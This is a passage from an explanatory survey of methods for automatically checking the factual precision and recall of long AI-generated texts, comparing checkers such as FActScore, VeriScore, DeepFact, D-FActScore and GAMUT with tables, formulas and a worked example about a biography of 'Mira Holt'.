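| FActScore | 64.6 | 47.4% | 31.0 | 35.9 |
| SAFE | 62.1 | 65.6% | 56.8 | 106.9 |
| VeriScore | 60.9 | 50.3% | 46.6 | 19.2 |
| FIRE | 69.3 | 48.1% | 32.0 | 37.7 |
| VeriFastScore | 65.0 | 36.3% | 46.1 | 15.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no search | 72.2 | 42.1% | 65.3 | none |
| EAVer (Qwen3-8B) | 74.1 | 35.9% | 74.2 | 3.1 |

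EAVer, the researchers' own system, is a small model trained to group related claims, search only when its confidence is low and reuse what it finds. It still accepted more than a third of the unsupported claims. Claude Opus 4.8 had a higher macro-F1 than all five older checkers without searching, but because it relied on what it learned in training, it would probably do worse on people with little written about them.

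The scores aren't strictly comparable, because a label counts only if the checker's claim is worded similarly enough to a human one. FActScore and FIRE matched relatively few of the human claims, so their macro-F1 covers a smaller part of the data.

Research reports are harder to check. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested checkers on 621 sentences from reports written by AI research agents. Using GPT-4.1, SAFE, VeriScore, FIRE and a similar checker called FactCheck-GPT labelled 52.5% to 58.5% of the sentences correctly. The published figures imply that about 60% of the sentences were supported, so labelling every sentence as supported would have been at least as accurate.

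The checkers erred mostly by rejecting supported sentences. VeriScore, for example, accepted only 37% of them. These checkers read short extracts from search results, but the evidence for a research claim is often spread across a whole paper. The researchers' own agent, which reads documents and asks follow-up questions about them, reached 83.4% with GPT-4.1, at a cost of $1.16 per claim, and 87.2% with GPT-5.

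People found the task difficult too. Specialists with PhD-level training checked reports in their own fields. The reports included hidden test claims with known answers, and the specialists labelled only 60.8% of these correctly. More than four fifths of the hidden claims contained deliberate errors, so rejecting every claim would have been more accurate.

Their accuracy rose to 90.9% after three rounds of reviewing verdicts and evidence from AI agents. Two of those rounds used versions of the agent that Huang and colleagues were proposing, so the final labels may favour it. This could exaggerate its advantage over older checkers, though probably not by enough to explain the 25-point gap.

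### When splitting removes context

A claim's meaning can change when a model extracts it from a sentence. For example, "Holt probably joined Argonne in 1999" might become "Holt joined Argonne in 1999", which is a stronger claim. A model can also split a sentence into fragments that are too vague to check.

Some researchers have therefore returned to checking whole sentences in some cases. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) first draws a graph of the entities in a sentence and the connections between them. If all the entities are connected and no two are more than three links apart, it checks the sentence whole. Otherwise, it checks each connection separately while still showing the model the full sentence. It writes smaller claims only for connections that it can't settle this way.

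Huang and colleagues also check whole sentences to avoid splitting errors, but they reject a sentence if any part of it lacks support. That brings back the problem FActScore was meant to solve, since a sentence with one wrong detail gets the same label as one that is wrong throughout.

### True claims about different people

A text can also be false even when each of its claims is true on its own. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) gives the example of a biography of Dick Hanley, written by a Llama 2 model, that says he was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year belongs to a swimmer called Dick Hanley, and the death year to an American football figure with the same name. The biography describes a person who never existed, but its FActScore is 100% because Wikipedia supports every claim in it.

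Their alternative, D-FActScore, adds two steps before the checking:

1. Put claims in the same group if the text would lead a reader to think they are about the same person.
2. Use entity linking to find the one person in the knowledge source who best matches the whole group.

The checker may then use only that person's page as evidence. Let $A_y$ be the set of claims in a text $y$, $A_{y,i}$ one group of them, and $C_i^*$ the page linked to that group. Counting each supported claim as 1 and every other claim as 0, the score is

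$$\text{D-FActScore}(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_i \sum_{a \in A_{y,i}} \mathbb{1}[\,C_i^* \text{ supports } a\,]$$

In another example, a biography of the explorer John Hemming also included details about two other men with that name. Its FActScore was 100% and its D-FActScore was 71%. A text that clearly describes two separate people does not get a lower D-FActScore for doing so, because each person has their own group and page.

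To test the method, Chiang and Lee collected 500 names, shared by an average of 4.6 people each on Wikipedia. They gave language models retrieved passages that could describe several of these people. When human annotators judged the output, the D-FActScores of two open models were 8% to 16% lower than their FActScores. The gap would be smaller for ordinary names, since the researchers chose these 500 to cause confusion.

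Unlike named-entity coverage, this method could catch a mix-up like the one in Fan and Gardent's biography of Ashley McKenzie, if the linker chose the right page. It would still have trouble with people who have no page, such as Mira Holt.

### Irrelevant, repeated and malformed claims

Amatya and colleagues found that VeriScore gives full credit to supported claims even when they are irrelevant or repeated. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one model wrote that it had no information about him and then described what garden designers do. VeriScore accepted statements such as "Garden designers design and plan gardens." In another biography, it counted two nearly identical claims that a woman was a community leader as separate supported facts.

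The researchers used a language model to filter out irrelevant claims. For models that wrote long answers, this lowered precision by 4 to 7 percentage points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on a set of more general prompts. They regard these drops as upper limits because the filter was too strict. Where two human annotators agreed on whether a claim was relevant, they confirmed 99% of the filter's decisions to keep a claim but only 55% of its decisions to remove one.

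The annotators, both members of the research team, examined 300 extracted items and agreed that 24 (8%) were not claims. Some of VeriScore's "claims" were bare song titles, which it labelled as supported. The sample contained equal numbers of each combination of automatic labels, so the 8% rate may not hold for VeriScore's output in general.

VeriScore's labels matched the annotators' on 84% of the claims where the two people agreed with each other. The annotators confirmed 97% of the claims it labeled supported, but only 65% of those it labeled unsupported. If those rates held for all claims, a reported precision of 35% would mean that about 57% of the claims were actually supported. This is a rough estimate, since it leaves out the claims on which the annotators disagreed.

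The choice of evidence mattered even more. The same claims from the untrained model's biographies had a precision of 35.1% when the checker searched the web and 14.0% when it used only the subject's Wikipedia article. Changing the source also changed the ranking of the models and affected scores more than any of the five training methods in the study did.

The list of claims can also change between runs. When the researchers ran VeriScore twice on the same responses, it extracted identical lists for fewer than half of them. A small difference between two systems' scores could therefore come from the splitting step alone.

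### Finding what a text leaves out

None of these repairs to precision can detect an omission. Dejl and colleagues tested three ways to find facts that appear in a set of background texts but not in a response:

- The **entailment method** splits the response and the background texts into claims, removes irrelevant ones, and compares the rest in pairs. A background claim counts as covered if a claim in the response entails it, directly or through other claims.
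- The **question-based method** writes questions about the texts, answers them from the response and from each background text, and compares the answers.
- The **end-to-end method** gives a language model everything at once and asks it to list the covered and missing facts.

The entailment method merges two claims if they entail each other, so a response gets no extra credit for repeating a fact. Claims that don't match stay separate, as in semantic entropy.

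The method needs many comparisons, however. With 10 claims from the response and 50 from the background texts, it makes

$$2 \times 10 \times 50 + 50 \times 49 = 3{,}450$$

judgements. Each one involves two claims without their context, which the researchers think is the main reason for its errors. A person who checked 50 outputs from each method would have found 24 fully correct for entailment, 33 for questions and 44 for the end-to-end method, according to the published human evaluation.

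In a larger automatic test, the researchers measured how often the scores were consistent with what they already knew about the responses. The best end-to-end version averaged 0.85 and the best question-based version 0.81. The question-based method depended less on which language model ran it. It also worked better on some long texts, where the end-to-end method occasionally missed a fact that was worded differently.

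### Penalising errors more than omissions

A recall score treats an omitted fact and a contradicted one alike. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between them in GAMUT, a benchmark of 1,813 questions about photographs. Each question has a list of checks, about 15 on average, divided into three tiers: answer-critical, valuable and context. A language model decides whether the response meets, partly meets, misses or contradicts each check.

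If $M$, $P$, $S$ and $C$ are the numbers of checks with those four verdicts, the score for a tier is

$$s = \frac{M + 0.5P - 2C}{M + P + S + 2C}$$

The final score is 0.6 times the answer-critical score, plus 0.3 times the valuable score and 0.1 times the context score. It ranges from −1 to 1.

Suppose the answer-critical checks for Mira Holt are her degree, her arrival at Argonne in 1999 and her medal. Her birthplace is the only valuable check, and her year of birth the only context check. The original text gives the degree, omits the medal and, if the judge treats "left" as contradicting "joined", contradicts the fact about Argonne. Its answer-critical score is

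$$\frac{1 - 2}{1 + 1 + 2} = -0.25$$

The text gives the birthplace but not the year, so the other two tiers score 1 and 0. The total is $0.6 \times (-0.25) + 0.3 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.15$.

| Version of the generated text | Recall | GAMUT score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2/5 | 0.15 |
| G3 deleted | 2/5 | 0.50 |
| G3 corrected from "left" to "joined" | 3/5 | 0.70 |

Deleting the false sentence improves the GAMUT score and leaves recall unchanged, but lowers named-entity coverage. No check concerns Holt's family, so G4 has no effect on the GAMUT score, and giving the wrong number of daughters would not lower it. A checklist can reveal errors only in the facts it covers, so it doesn't replace a check on precision.

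The best of the 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 58.7%. It missed 29.2% of the checks and contradicted 4.1%. Omissions outnumbered contradictions for every model, which fits Jafari and colleagues' conclusion that current models have more trouble with recall than precision. Part of the difficulty was recognising the subject of the photograph. When Chen and colleagues named the subject in the question, Gemini's score rose to 73.7%.

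Using two other language models as judges gave the same or nearly the same ranking. But Gemini 3.1 Pro also drafted the questions and checklists, which people then revised. This could favour answers that cover what Gemini would include, whichever model does the judging.

### Where small entailment models still help

Entailment models trained on sentence pairs can still judge single claims. In the test of increasingly inaccurate answers described earlier, Gharsallah and colleagues had a language model extract the claims and a small pretrained entailment model, nli-deberta-v3-large, judge them. They compared this method with RAGAS, a widely used evaluation toolkit that follows the same steps but uses GPT-4o-mini to judge the claims.

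Each answer had five versions with progressively more errors, so the ideal correlation with the level of error is −1.

| Method | Pearson correlation | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Six language models grading whole answers | −0.62 to −0.74 | −0.70 to −0.86 |
| RAGAS with GPT-4o-mini | −0.87 | −0.95 |
| Claim splitting and a small entailment model | −0.82 to −0.83 | −0.94 to −0.96 |

The small model ranked the versions about as well as GPT-4o-mini did. Splitting the answers with a 70-billion-parameter model instead of a 12-billion-parameter one made almost no difference. The comparison with whole-answer judges is less conclusive because those judges were open models with at most 70 billion parameters and could give only whole-number grades from 1 to 5. Stronger judges or a finer scale might have done better.

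The test also suited entailment unusually well. The altered answers kept most of the correct version's wording and order and contained no true additions like G4. The reference was short and covered everything in the correct answer, so an unsupported claim was almost certainly an error. Dejl and colleagues, by contrast, had to compare claims from several texts, often without enough context, and they used a large language model even for the entailment step because many claims required background knowledge.

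Small entailment models are therefore most useful after another model has produced clear, self-contained claims and when the relevant evidence is short and already available, as in checking a description against a table of restaurant facts. They can also save a lot of money when there are many claims. MiniCheck, which did better than the other scores on single SummEval summaries, has a 770-million-parameter version that matches GPT-4's accuracy on a standard benchmark at about 1/400 of the cost, according to Gharsallah and colleagues. For a biography of someone like Holt, a small model could check the claim that she joined Argonne in 1999 against a sentence from her employment record, but another system would have to find that record first.
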